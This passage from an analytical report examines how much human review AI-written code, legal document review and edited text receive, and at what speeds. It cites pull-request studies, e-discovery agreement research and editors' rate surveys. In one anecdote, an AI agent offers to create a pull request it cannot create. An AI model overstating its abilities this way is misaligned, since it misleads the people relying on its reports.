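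There are two reasons q might fall. AI tools make faults easier to patch, so developers have less reason to undo the whole change, and if fewer people have read the code, fewer will trace a problem back to it. The error could also be in the opposite direction. If AI-written changes contained fewer defects before review, reverts could stay flat even though reviewers caught a smaller share of them, so the revert rate alone cannot distinguish these cases.

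He and his colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, each developer opened 2.6 times as many pull requests for bug fixes as before, and 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. This gives some cause for concern because the extra fixes might repair faults in new AI-written code, though they might instead clear a backlog of old faults. The data did not include the company's issue tracker, which could have helped settle this.

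They did look for repairs indirectly. Within a week of an AI-authored change being merged, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other changes, and 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there. Since defects should not cause people to add features, most of the increase in bug fixes probably reflects busier authors rather than extra repairs. The test covers only fixes by the same author within two weeks, so it would miss a defect that a colleague found a month later. It also cannot link a fix to the change that caused the fault.

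Measuring yield requires a count of the defects that surfaced later, in testing and use. Neither He et al. nor the other field studies discussed below had one.

### Open-source projects

Bodkin and colleagues covered far more projects, though in less depth. They analysed 2,135 public repositories from AI developers, over periods that included the first quarter of 2024 and the nine months to June 2026. They counted a pull request as AI-written if it carried a trace of a coding agent, such as a standard line in the commit message, an agent's account name or a branch name typical of agents. By the second quarter of 2026, 17% of pull requests had such a trace.

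Bodkin and colleagues put 42 accounts in a separate group, which they call fleet operators. Each merged at least 300 pull requests in one of the quarters studied, which suggests automation. However, they defined the group by volume alone and did not check how much of the code AI had written.

In the table, the pooled rate is the share of all merged pull requests that a human other than the author reviewed. The weighted rate averages the rates of individual projects, giving more weight to projects with more core contributors. Some early-2024 figures combine three monthly values, and the last column is calculated from the published counts.

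| Group | Human review, pooled | Human review, weighted | Comments per 1,000 lines | Comments per reviewed change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accounts, early 2024 | 77% | 70–74% | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| No trace of AI, June 2026 | 79% | 78% | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Trace of AI, June 2026 | 71% | 78% | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Fleet operators, early 2024 | 49% | 37–45% | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Fleet operators, June 2026 | 20% | 44% | 0.8 | 0.6 |

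In the pooled figures, AI-written changes got less human review than others in every month from October 2025 on, typically by about eight percentage points. The gap disappears when projects are weighted by their number of contributors. To see how weighting can change the result, suppose a project with 10 contributors merges 900 AI-written changes and reviews 60% of them, while a project with 90 contributors merges 100 and reviews 80%. Pooling the changes gives a review rate of 62%, while weighting by contributors gives 78%. The gap in the real data therefore seems to come largely from projects that merge many AI-written changes per contributor.

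The weighting matters even more for fleet operators. Their pooled review rate fell from about half to a fifth, but their weighted rate in June 2026 was about the same as in early 2024. That weighted rate is very uncertain because it comes from only 65 projects. Among projects active in every quarter, Bodkin and colleagues found a pooled rate of 44% in June 2026, so much of the drop comes from projects that were not active in every quarter.

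The weighted rate describes review habits in the projects where most contributors work, while the pooled rate is the better measure of how much code was merged without human review. Humans reviewed 76% of merged changes across all groups in early 2024 and 68% in June 2026. The rate for changes without a trace of AI hardly moved, so the decline came from AI-written changes and from fleet operators, whose share of merged changes had tripled to about 15%. The sample had also gained many projects by then, so the two percentages don't cover the same set of projects.

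The large drop in comments per thousand lines is partly due to longer changes. The average reviewed change with no trace of AI grew from about 370 lines in early 2024 to 600 in June 2026, and the average AI-written one had 770. A few huge changes raise these averages, and the counts include generated files. Comments per reviewed change fell by only about a quarter, from 1.5 to 1.1, and AI-written changes received as many comments as the rest.

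The decline could mean that reviewers are skimming, or that the additional lines are repetitive and need little discussion. Defects per line can likewise fall in a large change even when the reviewer is careful. Bodkin and colleagues say only that the decline suggests reduced attention, which seems right.

The comparison between AI-written and other code is also unclear because many uses of AI leave no trace. Developers can paste in generated code, some tools add no marker by default, and a common way of merging changes erases the markers. The group with no trace of AI must therefore contain a good deal of AI-written code, which may help explain why comments per line fell by more than half in that group as well.

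*On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) compared pull requests in popular open-source projects. Among merged pull requests that a person had written with an AI agent, 79% had no comment or review from anyone except the author and AI bots, compared with 20% of those that people had submitted without a detected agent. Pull requests from an agent's own account almost always got some human attention, and nearly half were rejected.

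Among AI-assisted changes, those from the least experienced contributors received the least scrutiny. Of the merged AI-assisted changes from people with no earlier code in the project, 87% had no outside comment or review, and they closed in about four hours on average. For ordinary human submissions, newcomers got slightly more reviews than established contributors.

Gao and colleagues suggest that the AI-assisted changes may have been easy tasks. Some of the supposed newcomers may also have been insiders. The researchers measured ownership only once, just before each project's first AI-assisted change, and did not link multiple usernames belonging to the same person. A developer who joined the team later and merged their own work would count as an outsider with no reviewer. The 79%, like the pooled rates above, could also come largely from a few busy projects.

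It is still far from the 29% of AI-written changes that lacked a human review in Bodkin and colleagues' June 2026 data. The two studies cover different projects and define AI-written code differently. Bodkin and colleagues also put high-volume accounts in a separate group, while Gao and colleagues kept them in. Neither percentage should serve as a general estimate for AI-written code.

The evidence from inside AI companies is mostly anecdotal. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". His remark may not be typical, but it suggests that code in public repositories may get more human review than code in private ones.

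### Longer conversations about AI-written code

Zhong and colleagues collected 278,790 code review conversations between people and AI agents, each attached to a specific block of code. They reported that human reviewers exchange 11.8% more rounds when they review AI-written code than when they review human-written code. The extra rounds don't necessarily mean closer scrutiny.

A round here is a single comment. When people reviewed human-written code, the average conversation had 1.76 comments, so an 11.8% increase brings it to about 1.97. Some or all of the increase may come from the AI agent, whose replies are also counted. In one 16-turn conversation, a reviewer asked an agent to move some changes into a separate pull request, and the agent offered to do so before explaining that it couldn't create pull requests.

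These longer exchanges were also less productive. When people reviewed human-written code, 48% of conversations led to a related code change without any back-and-forth between humans and agents, compared with 17.5% for AI-written code. Reviewers used 17% of their opening comments on AI-written code to try to understand the change, compared with 31% for human-written code. They more often proposed a fix when the code was AI-written.

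Only 6,519 of the conversations involved a person reviewing AI-written code. Approvals without comments and unreviewed changes leave no conversation, so the study cannot show whether AI-written code gets more review overall. The pattern is compatible with the findings of He and colleagues, who also saw slightly more comments on AI-authored changes while human review coverage was falling.

Most of the conversations (155,397) started with a comment from an AI reviewer, and more than 85% of these ended without any reply. Developers adopted 16.6% of the code that AI reviewers suggested, compared with 56.5% of the code that human reviewers suggested. In a sample of rejected AI suggestions that had drawn a response, Zhong and colleagues found that 29% were wrong or would have broken the code. Adoption rates don't measure yield, so an AI reviewer whose advice people usually ignore might still catch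 serious defects. But these figures make it unsafe to assume that automated review at the company whose output doubled replaced what its human reviewers used to do.

AI-written changes may take longer to settle partly because reviewers have to do work the author used to do. Rahman, Alam and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners with code review experience for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026). Few objected to AI-written code as such. They were willing to review it if the change was limited in scope, the author had explained the reasons for it and tested it properly, and somebody would answer questions and maintain the code later. Otherwise, the reviewer has to work out the purpose of the change and test it before judging it. Two changes of equal length can therefore take very different amounts of expert time, depending on how well the author prepared them.

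Rahman and colleagues also describe research by Duma and colleagues, who found that many AI-generated pull requests received no review. Where people took part, they were often steering the agent instead of checking its code independently, though a log would record both as human review.

### How many minutes do reviewers spend reading?

Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company, then surveyed its staff in July and August 2026 and received 2,590 usable responses. The median respondent reported reviewing for 6 to 10 hours a week. The survey went to people who had recently commented on a pull request, so the figure describes active reviewers rather than all developers. Of those invited, 9% responded, and they estimated their hours from memory.

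Reviewers also spend those hours differently. Of the 322 people who answered the question, 71% agreed that their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. More than half said they spent more effort checking that a change addressed the right problem. Some interviewees welcomed the shift because AI tools had already dealt with many small faults. But reviewers also described receiving more and larger pull requests from authors who had not taken enough care over them, which tired reviewers and led to shallow or skipped reviews.

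A reviewer who concentrates on design may do that job well at 1,000 lines an hour, but that speed is not comparable with Fagan's rates, which are for finding defects. In the survey, people who used AI for review found it no easier to keep up with the number of pull requests.

Newman and colleagues report only hours, and the repository studies count lines without measuring how long review took. Review logs record when somebody opened a pull request, commented on it and approved it, but rarely how long anyone spent reading. Suppose a reviewer approves a 61-line change three hours after it arrives. The review rate was 183 lines an hour if the reviewer spent 20 minutes on it, but 1,830 if they spent two minutes. The log would be identical in both cases, and dividing the lines by the three hours would give about 20 lines an hour, which is wrong in both.

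The 20% longer review time for AI-authored changes likewise mixes reading with waiting, and nothing in the data separates the two.

The logs can still be used to estimate how many hours careful reading would have taken. At the company studied by He and colleagues, the average active developer changed about 5,200 lines a month in early 2025 and 12,500 in April 2026. At 200 lines an hour, one person would need 26 hours to read a month's work in early 2025 and 63 hours to read the work from April 2026. Someone who reviews for 6 to 10 hours a week, as in Newman and colleagues' survey, spends 26 to 43 hours a month on it.

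If the company had as many reviewers as authors, and each spent that much time on review, they could just about have read all the code at the guideline speed before the mandate. By April 2026, each would have had to spend at least 20 more hours a month, read faster or leave some code unread. The records show that reviewers left more code unreviewed, but not whether they also read the rest faster or how many defects they missed as a result.

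## How fast do lawyers review documents, and how reliable are their decisions?

Code review logs rarely show how long anyone spent reading. Review speed is better known in law, because lawyers who review documents for a court case usually charge by the hour or by the document. Researchers have also compared the decisions that different groups of lawyers made on the same documents, which gives some idea of how reliable those decisions are.

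In American civil cases, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, in a process called discovery. Lawyers call a document responsive if it falls within a demand. Document review is the work of finding the responsive documents among what may be millions of emails and files.

Document review usually takes two passes. The first sorts documents into responsive and non-responsive. The second covers only the responsive ones and is slower, because reviewers are looking for material that their client may withhold or must protect. This includes privileged communications, such as a request for legal advice, and confidential business information.

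### Documents per hour

A document can be a two-line email, a spreadsheet or a scanned contract. When the US Justice Department examined Verizon's purchase of MCI, another telephone company, Verizon collected about 1.5 million emails, 600,000 scanned documents and 300,000 loose files. *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery* (Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot, 2010) later used the review of this material to study how consistent lawyers are.

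Counting documents can also overstate the number of decisions, because reviewers often judge an email and its attachments together, as a family. Thomas Barnett and Svetlana Godjevac describe such a collection in *Workshop on Setting Standards for Searching Electronically Stored Information In Discovery Proceedings* (DESI IV, 2011), with 28,209 documents in 12,272 families, or about 2.3 documents per family. At that ratio, a lawyer reviewing 50 documents an hour would make only about 22 decisions an hour.

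Few published review speeds come from timing people at work. One of them comes from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a US government project that tests search methods. According to Roitblat and colleagues, volunteers in its 2008 legal exercise judged an average of 21.5 documents an hour. Most were law students, and they were reading tobacco company papers that software had converted from scanned images, often with errors. Paid reviewers with cleaner text would probably go faster.

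In 2013 the lawyer Ralph Losey estimated the cost of reviewing 25,000 documents. He assumed that contract lawyers, whom firms hire for a single project, would do the first pass at 75 documents an hour, which he considered very fast for them. For the second pass he assumed 20 an hour, including the time to list the privileged documents. *Where the Money Goes* (2012), a study by the American research institute RAND, puts the highest credible claim for human review at about 100 documents an hour.

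| Task | Documents per hour | Time per document | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging relevance, TREC volunteers (Roitblat and colleagues) | 21.5 | 2 minutes 47 seconds | Recorded average |
| First pass, contract lawyers (Losey) | 75 | 48 seconds | Planning assumption |
| Simple documents, experienced and motivated reviewers (RAND) | 100 | 36 seconds | Highest claim |
| Second pass for privilege and confidentiality (Losey) | 20 | 3 minutes | Planning assumption |

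At Losey's speeds, a first pass through 1,000 documents at 75 an hour takes 13.3 hours. The second pass, at 20 an hour, covers only the documents that the first pass marks as responsive. In his example, that share is 10%, so the second pass adds 5 hours, for a total of 18.3. If 30% were marked as responsive, the total would be 28.3 hours. The second pass takes longer than the first once the share exceeds about 27%.

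Current prices are roughly in line with these speeds. ComplexDiscovery's *The Pricing Pulse* (2026) reports a survey of 53 people in the trade. The most common hourly price for lawyers working remotely was $25 to $40. The most common price per document was $0.50 to $1.00, although more respondents said they did not know than chose this range. Dividing the hourly price by the price per document gives 25 to 80 documents an hour. This is only a rough check, because the two prices may come from different firms and different kinds of work.

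The total cost of a review is a much weaker guide to reading speed. Verizon's lawyers reviewed 1.6 million items for $13.6 million, or $8.50 each, far above the prices in the survey. The review used 225 lawyers and ran 16 hours a day, seven days a week, for about four months. If all of them had worked all of those hours, they would have averaged fewer than four documents an hour each. They surely worked fewer hours, but the published totals don't show how many.

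### RAND's limit on human speed

RAND asked eight very large companies for at least five cases each in which they had handed over electronic documents, and received usable cost data on 57 cases. Review typically accounted for about 73% of the cost, processing the files for 19%, and collecting them for 8%. The companies chose the cases themselves, and RAND warns that the results don't generalise even to large corporations.

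The cost of review would have to fall by about three-quarters to match the cost of processing. RAND concluded that faster reading could not achieve this. At 100 documents an hour, a reviewer has 36 seconds for each. A trained speed reader can skim about 1,000 words a minute while understanding roughly half of them. In 36 seconds they could skim 600 words, or about a page and a half, with no time left to open the document, think about it or click a button.

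This is a good argument about reading, but reviewers can often sort a document without reading all of it. They can mark a lunch invitation as non-responsive after one line. In the 2009 TREC exercise, a team from the University of Waterloo went through about 50,000 documents at 20 a minute. Software had ranked the documents by how likely they were to be relevant, and the reviewer recorded each decision with a single key. The team's final results were good, with recall between 67% and 87% on its four topics. This doesn't contradict RAND's limit, which is for unassisted review, but it suggests that the limit depends on how hard the decisions are and how much sorting the software has already done.

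RAND also looked at software that groups similar documents, for example by gathering all the emails in one conversation. Vendors claimed that this raised review speeds to 200, 300 or even 500 documents an hour. RAND thought such speeds were possible only if reviewers routinely applied one decision to dozens or hundreds of documents. They would then be examining a smaller fraction of the documents, perhaps without reading any faster.

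The same goes for the highest rates. Losey reports that he completed a first-pass review of 699,082 documents with AI software at an average of 13,444 an hour. That is nearly four documents a second for 52 hours, so the software must have sorted most of them without his opening them. Using 13,444 as r in the formula for hours would treat the software's work as human reading.

### How often do reviewers agree?

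Lawyers measure the quality of a review by its recall and precision. Recall is the share of all responsive documents that the review finds, the equivalent of yield in code inspection. Precision is the share of the documents marked responsive that really are. If 100 documents in a collection are responsive, and a reviewer marks 120 documents, 80 of them correctly, recall is 80% and precision is 67%. Low recall can lead to court penalties, while low precision wastes money and can mean that lawyers hand damaging material to the other side.

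People are poor judges of what share of the relevant documents they have found. Roitblat and colleagues describe a 1985 study by Blair and Maron, in which lawyers and professional searchers looked for documents about a train accident. The searchers and lawyers believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant ones, but had found about 20%. One reason was that the people involved had called the accident an "incident", a "situation" or a "problem", and the searchers had not thought of all these words.

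Both measures depend on knowing which documents are truly responsive, and an experienced lawyer usually decides that. Barnett and Godjevac's study shows that this standard can be unreliable. A company that wanted to choose a review firm had five firms and two sets of outside lawyers code the same 28,209 documents. Each group had 6 to 17 lawyers, who received about three hours of training on the subject, a written protocol and a binder of case materials. The company had hoped to use the outside lawyers' decisions as the standard, but it decided that neither set was accurate enough, and it never chose a firm.

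The share of families marked as responsive ranged from 23% to 54% across the seven groups. All seven agreed on only 43% of the families, and most of those were non-responsive. On average, two groups agreed on 75% of the families.

Agreement of 75% sounds respectable, but two groups that guessed would also agree fairly often. Researchers correct for this with a measure called kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

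Group B marked 54.2% of the families as responsive, the most of any group, and group D marked 23.1%, the least. The two groups agreed on 65.5% of the families. If they had marked families at random in those proportions, both would have said "responsive" for 12.5% and "non-responsive" for 35.3%, so they would have agreed on 47.8% by chance. Kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is therefore (65.5 − 47.8) / (100 − 47.8) = 0.34. That was the lowest value for any pair of groups, and the highest was 0.70.

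Most of the disagreement between groups B and D was over families that B marked as responsive and D rejected. There were 3,976 of these, compared with only 205 that D marked and B rejected. B also marked between 87% and 98% of the families that each of the other groups marked. B may have read the demand more broadly, or the others may have missed documents that B caught. The counts fit either explanation, and there is no trusted standard to decide between them.

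### The same decisions, marked against different standards

Roitblat and colleagues studied a real review by Verizon's lawyers, the results of which had gone to the government. About two years later, two teams of five experienced reviewers judged a random sample of 5,000 of the documents without knowing the original decisions. Team A agreed with the original review on 76% of the documents and Team B on 72%. The teams agreed with each other on 70%.

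These percentages overstate how consistent the reviewers were, because most of the documents were non-responsive. Someone who marked every document in the sample non-responsive would have agreed with the original review 90% of the time. Agreement was much lower on the 488 documents that the original lawyers had marked as responsive. Team A marked 49% of those as responsive, and Team B marked 54%.

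Oot, a senior lawyer at Verizon who co-wrote the study, then settled the 1,487 documents on which the two teams disagreed. His decisions, together with those on which the teams had agreed, form another possible standard. The table shows how much the scores depend on the standard used. The figures for the settled standard are calculated from the published counts.

| Reviewers | Standard | Recall | Precision |
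|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | Original review | 49% | 20% |
| Team A | Settled re-review | 77% | 61% |
| Team B | Original review | 54% | 18% |
| Team B | Settled re-review | 84% | 56% |
| Original lawyers | Settled re-review | 23% | 44% |

Team A's precision triples between its two rows, although its decisions are the same in both. The settled standard overstates both teams' accuracy, because any mistake they shared counts as correct. The original lawyers do badly against it, but they may have interpreted the government's demand more narrowly. Roitblat and colleagues do not claim to know which documents were relevant. They point out that how broadly lawyers interpret a demand can depend on the opponent, the risks and how much they know about the case at the time.

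A recall of 80% therefore means that a review found 80% of the documents one particular lawyer would have chosen. If two equally qualified lawyers would choose different documents, no reviewer can score 100% against both.

### How much of the disagreement is plain error?

Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack argued, in another paper for the DESI IV Workshop, that most disagreement has a simpler cause. They used the 2009 TREC exercise, in which law students and professional reviewers judged documents from Enron, the bankrupt energy company. Teams could appeal any decision to the senior lawyer who had written the guidelines for that topic, and who made the final ruling. They appealed about 5% of decisions and won 89% of those appeals.

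Grossman and Cormack examined up to 50 overturned decisions from each category and found that the senior lawyer had been clearly right in nearly 90% of cases. They had expected the decisions to be borderline, but only about 5% were open to argument. Some of the original decisions were plain mistakes rather than differences of opinion about relevance. A contract lawyer looking for documents about destroying or keeping records had rejected an email whose writer said he would be shredding until 11 a.m. Another reviewer, looking for documents about fantasy football, had rejected a request to pay $80 in fantasy football dues.

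The method probably made clear errors seem more common than they are. Grossman and Cormack say that each stage of selection favoured controversial documents. But the teams had more reason to appeal decisions they expected to overturn, and the sample included only successful appeals, so borderline documents would often have dropped out. Both researchers had also been involved in the exercise, as they acknowledge.

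Some decisions are also errors only because of how the senior lawyer defined the topic. In a related sample of 211 responsive documents that professional reviewers had missed, 65% were responsive on any reasonable reading. Another 31% were responsive only under the topic's guidelines. One of these was an automatic warning that a mailbox was nearly full, which the senior lawyer treated as a document about deleting records.

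Even the senior lawyers were not fully consistent. Grossman, one of them, re-examined ten of her own decisions that Cormack had questioned. She clearly repeated her original ruling on five, reversed it on three and called two arguable. These were the hardest cases, so the result is weak evidence about her work in general. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) cites figures for a state archivist who judged the same records at two different times. The overlap, meaning the number of documents chosen both times divided by the number chosen at least once, ranged from 60% to 81%. Overlap between different professional reviewers was 16% to 35% in the studies the paper cites.

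The evidence supports both explanations. Reviewers miss obvious documents, and a second reader or a check of a sample can catch many of them. But when the lawyer in charge has not said how broadly to interpret a demand, additional readers may only interpret it in more ways.

### People against software

If human decisions are this variable, software that agrees with reviewers as often as they agree with each other is a reasonable substitute, and Roitblat and colleagues used that test. Two commercial systems classified Verizon's documents and agreed with the original review on 83% and 84% of them, more than either human team. The systems' recall (46% and 53%) was similar to the teams', and their precision (27% and 29%) was somewhat better. One system had used the re-review teams' settled decisions, but not the original decisions that served as the standard.

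The 2009 TREC exercise allowed a stronger comparison because the senior lawyers' rulings provided a better standard for judging accuracy. Grossman and Cormack compared the first-pass reviewers with two teams that used software to choose which documents people should read, a method called technology-assisted review. Across five topics, the software teams averaged 77% recall and 85% precision, compared with 59% and 32% for the first-pass reviewers. Only the difference in precision was statistically significant. On average, the software teams read only about 2% of the collection.

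This is good evidence that technology-assisted review can beat ordinary manual review, but not that it usually does. Grossman and Cormack chose the two of eleven teams that seemed most likely to beat manual review, and Cormack had run one of them. Human recall ranged from 25% to 80% across topics, and on the football topic the professional reviewers did as well as the software.

The low human precision is not as bad as it looks, because responsive documents were so rare. Suppose that 100 documents in 10,000 are responsive. A reviewer who finds 60 of them and wrongly marks 1.3% of the rest will mark 129 irrelevant documents, so precision is only 32%. With the same error rates, the reviewer would have a precision of 98% in a collection where half the documents were responsive. Precision in one collection is therefore a poor guide to precision in another where responsive documents are more or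 less common.

### What do people still check when a language model does the sorting?

Language models now do much of the first-pass reading that lawyers used to do, and law firms have strong reasons to use them. *AI implementation 03* (Jones, Bourke and colleagues, 2025) describes a case at an Australian law firm with 34,000 documents to review and one week before a court deadline. At 50 documents an hour, the first pass would take 680 hours, which is a 40-hour week for 17 lawyers.

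The most informative recent test comes from Redgrave, an American law firm. It compared aiR for Review, a language model tool, with contract lawyers using older software that learned from their decisions and chose what they read next. Keeling says in *Results Are In* that the firm deliberately picked a difficult set of about 45,000 documents from a public archive on the opioid industry.

Cormack and Grossman later reanalysed the data. An expert lawyer had judged a random sample of 1,000 documents and found 73 responsive. The language model had found 64 of those (88%) and the contract lawyers 47 (64%), but the model's precision was lower, at 29% against the lawyers' 39%. The headline result therefore depends on a difference of 17 documents, as judged by one person.

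Cormack and Grossman's main objection is that the two methods had different tasks. The older software's selections counted only if a contract lawyer also marked the document as responsive, while the language model's counted without human approval. When both needed a lawyer's approval, recall was 64% for the older software and 59.5% for the language model. When neither did, recall was 97% for the older software and 88% for the language model. The 97% is unimpressive, though, because the older software selected 34,409 of the 45,004 documents, and about nine in ten of those would have been irrelevant by the expert's standard. Cormack and Grossman accept that using it this way would probably cost too much.

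The requirement for human approval explains most of the change, because the contract lawyers rejected about a third of the documents that the expert considered responsive. If the lawyers have the final say, no software can raise recall much above two-thirds.

Cormack and Grossman also trained an older kind of machine-learning software on 2,000 of the contract lawyers' decisions, and it did about as well as the language model. A lawyer reviewing 50 documents an hour would take 40 hours to make that many decisions. Cormack and Grossman developed this method, so they too have an interest in the outcome.

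*Putting Gen AI to the Test*, published by the tool's vendor, Relativity, goes much further and advertises a 98% reduction in lawyers' review hours from the same study. Two percent of the contract lawyers' 34,409 documents is 688, fewer than the 1,000 that the expert read to check the result. Unless the expert worked much faster than the contract lawyers, the 98% figure seems to leave out the time spent on that check.

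Skipping the first pass saves about 690 hours at 50 documents an hour, but that figure may also leave out later work. Judging from the sample, the language model marked about 10,100 documents in the whole collection as responsive, against 5,400 for the contract lawyers. At Losey's 20 documents an hour, a second pass over the model's set would take about 500 hours instead of 270. The extra 230 hours would cancel a third of the saving, though the larger set would also contain more of what the expert wanted.

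People in such a review still write the model's instructions, judge a random sample and check responsive documents for privilege. Cormack and Grossman do not report how long the expert spent on the 1,000 documents. At 20 to 50 documents an hour, the work would have taken 20 to 50 hours, and it would take about the same time for a collection of a million. But the sample contained only 73 responsive documents, so the language model's recall could plausibly have been anywhere from 78% to 94%.

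Results also vary a good deal between collections. *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review* (2026) compared the same tool with the coding of human reviewers and reported recall of 89%, almost the same as in the Redgrave test, but precision of 85%, about three times as high. The difference in precision may come from how common responsive documents were, or from whose decisions counted as correct. The tool was less reliable at identifying which issues in the case a document concerned.

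### Sorting is not a search for defects

Lawyers who review 50 to 100 documents an hour are sorting them, making one short decision per document. These rates could help estimate the work of sorting AI agents' messages by whether they need attention, but they are far too high for checking whether a machine-written contract protects the client or whether a report's conclusions follow from its evidence. The slower second pass is also sorting, since the reviewer decides whether a document is privileged rather than whether it is correct.

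Checking legal invoices is closer to finding defects, because reviewers go through each charge and look for breaches of the client's billing rules. *Better Bill GPT* (Whitehouse, Lincoln and colleagues, 2025) compared lawyers and billing specialists with language models, using the F-score, which combines recall and precision and is high only when both are. On individual charges, the best group of people scored 43% and the best models 81%. The researchers work for Onit, a legal software company, so the models' lead needs independent confirmation. But the human score suggests that experienced people can do poorly at finding faults even with written rules to check against.

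## How many words an hour can editors and proofreaders check?

Editors, like people who check legal invoices, use written rules to find faults. But editors read every sentence and usually correct a fault as soon as they find it. The trade measures speed in manuscript pages per hour, where a manuscript page is 250 words, however much text fits on the printed page.

### What each kind of editor looks for

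Suppose a book contains this sentence: "The Hubble telescope, launched in 1991, has send back images that are successful in terms of their quality." It has three faults, and different people would catch them.

The Editorial Freelancers Association, whose members are mostly American freelancers, describes the main jobs in its *Editorial services definitions*. Proofreaders look for typographical errors, such as "send" for "sent", and formatting mistakes just before publication. In traditional publishing they also compare the latest version with the previous one to check that all the changes were made correctly. Copyeditors work at an earlier stage on spelling, grammar, usage, punctuation and cross-references. According to Editors Canada's *What editors charge*, copyeditors also check that the facts in a text are consistent with each other, so they would query a date if another chapter gave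 a different one.

Line editors correct errors too, but their main job is to improve the language, for example by replacing "successful in terms of their quality" with "sharp". Fact-checkers confirm each statement that the text presents as fact. If the book dated the launch to 1991 throughout, only a fact-checker could be relied on to look it up and find that it took place in 1990.

Editors differ on whether editing includes checking facts. UC San Diego Extended Studies' *What is copyediting and how does it differ from proofreading* includes checking an important date in a copyeditor's work. The Australian Government Style Manual's *Editing and proofreading* treats checking names, dates and quotations as a separate task from substantive editing, and says this checking should happen before any editing begins. A client who pays for "editing" may therefore get no fact-checking.

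### Speeds that editors report

The most recent figures come from the Editorial Freelancers Association's *2026 Rate Chart* (2026), based on a survey of over 1,100 members about their work in 2025. For science manuscripts that academics intend to publish, copyeditors cover 5 to 8 pages an hour (1,250 to 2,000 words) and proofreaders cover 6 to 11 (1,500 to 2,750 words). Line editors cover 5 to 8.5 pages, almost the same as copyeditors, although they are supposed to do more. Perhaps they get cleaner manuscripts, or perhaps many editors do both jobs at once and choose one label.

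These are self-reported medians with a band around each, and plenty of editors work outside the bands. According to the Editorial Freelancers Association's *2023 Rates Survey*, members who charged by the project calculated their own pages per hour for an earlier survey in 2020. In one of the association's examples, an editor spends about 20 hours on a 40,000-word novel, or 8 pages an hour. Such a rate covers the whole job, including any second pass, so it is lower than the rate for a single reading.

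Some rows of the 2026 chart are probably based on very few answers, because members responded only about services they offer. For legal text, the chart gives 8 to 10.5 pages an hour for copyediting, 12.5 to 15 for proofreading and 14.5 to 17 for line editing. The last two ranges are hard to believe together, because improving the style of a legal document should take longer than checking it for misprints.

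Dividing the hourly prices in the chart by the per-page prices gives a rough check on the reported speeds. Copyeditors of academic science charge $50 to $65 an hour, or $9.38 to $12.50 a page. The midpoints of those prices imply 5.3 pages an hour, somewhat below the midpoint of the reported speeds (6.5). For proofreading, the same calculation gives 5.9 pages an hour, well below the reported midpoint of 8.5. Editors may earn more when they charge by the page, or they may overestimate how fast they work. A planner would be safer using the lower half of each range of speeds.

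Older guidance is a little slower. Editors Canada reproduces these ranges from the 2019 edition of *The Copyeditor's Handbook*, by Amy Einsohn and Marilyn Schwartz:

| Task | Difficult text, pages per hour | Standard text, pages per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Proofreading | 4–6 | 6–9 |
| Copyediting | 2–4 | 4–7 |
| Stylistic or structural editing | 1–2 | 2–3 |

In *How fast can you edit?*, Enslen compared copyediting speeds from seven sources, including the handbook's previous edition and the association's chart at the time. They ranged from 4 to 10 pages an hour, and she puts the consensus at about six, or 1,500 words. This agreement is weaker evidence than seven independent estimates would be, since the writers of such guides probably know each other's figures. Enslen also warns that the rate drops to three pages an hour when a manuscript is single-spaced, which is the same number of words,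 because each page holds twice as many. Dividing a single-spaced report's page count by six therefore gives only half the hours the job needs.

In *How to Hire & Work With an Academic Copyeditor*, Belcher expects a thorough copyeditor to cover 2 to 5 pages an hour, or 500 to 1,250 words. Her fastest speed is the slowest in the association's range for the same kind of work. The gap may be due partly to how thorough she expects the editing to be and partly to the state of the manuscripts she has in mind.

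Editing speed depends heavily on the state of the manuscript. The Chartered Institute of Editing and Proofreading (CIEP) asked several experienced members how fast they work. Hazel Bird's records of more than 600 projects show speeds from 250 words an hour to, very occasionally, 10,000. Sue Littleford's fastest speed is three times her slowest, and she works more slowly on bibliographies than on ordinary text. Louise Bolotin averaged about 2,500 words an hour. She could reach 3,000 when the writer had already checked the text carefully, but dropped to 1,000 to 1,500 when it needed a lot of rewriting.

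Bolotin divided the number of words by all the time she spent on a job, including administration and reading the client's style guide. Her rates therefore already include overhead, so adding o in the formula for hours would count it twice.

Editors do not keep up these speeds for a full working week. Editors Canada says an experienced freelancer typically bills 20 to 25 hours a week, and its 2020 survey found a median of 20. At 20 hours, a copyeditor working at 1,250 to 2,000 words an hour would get through 25,000 to 40,000 words a week. Some freelancers may not have had more work, so the limit for a salaried editor could be higher.

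### Fact-checking

Checking whether a text is true takes far longer than checking whether it is well written. *The State of Fact-Checking in Science Journalism* (Borel, Sheikh and colleagues, 2018) draws on 301 survey responses and 91 interviews with editors, journalists, fact-checkers and journalism teachers. At magazines with a formal process, a fact-checker who did not work on the story goes through it line by line and compares each claim with the writer's source material. Sometimes the checker interviews the sources again or finds new ones.

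*Discover* magazine's targets for fact-checking were three to four hours for a 235-word item and 25 hours for a 3,100-word feature. That is 59 to 78 words an hour for the short item and 124 for the feature. Both targets fit a model of about 1.7 hours of setup for any story, followed by checking at about 133 words an hour. Any two points fit a line, so this is only a convenient summary, and the targets are the magazine's expectations rather than recorded times. Judging by these targets, fact-checking a feature takes roughly ten to sixteen times as long as copyediting it. The time needed to check a long report therefore depends far more on whether anybody has to verify the claims than on how fast the editor is.

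The association's 2026 chart lists a fact-checking rate of 25 pages, or 6,250 words, an hour. That is fifty times *Discover*'s target for a feature and faster than any of the chart's proofreading rates. The same row lists prices of $60 to $72.50 a page and $50 to $60 an hour, but at 25 pages an hour, the page price works out to at least $1,500 an hour. Because these figures are inconsistent, the row is not a sound basis for planning.

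Checking time also depends on how well the writer has documented the work. Many magazines ask writers to mark which source supports each fact and to supply transcripts and contacts. At least nine editors told Borel and colleagues that the quality of this documentation varied greatly between journalists. Reviewers of AI-written code have a similar complaint. If a report lacks usable sources, the checker has to repeat the research.

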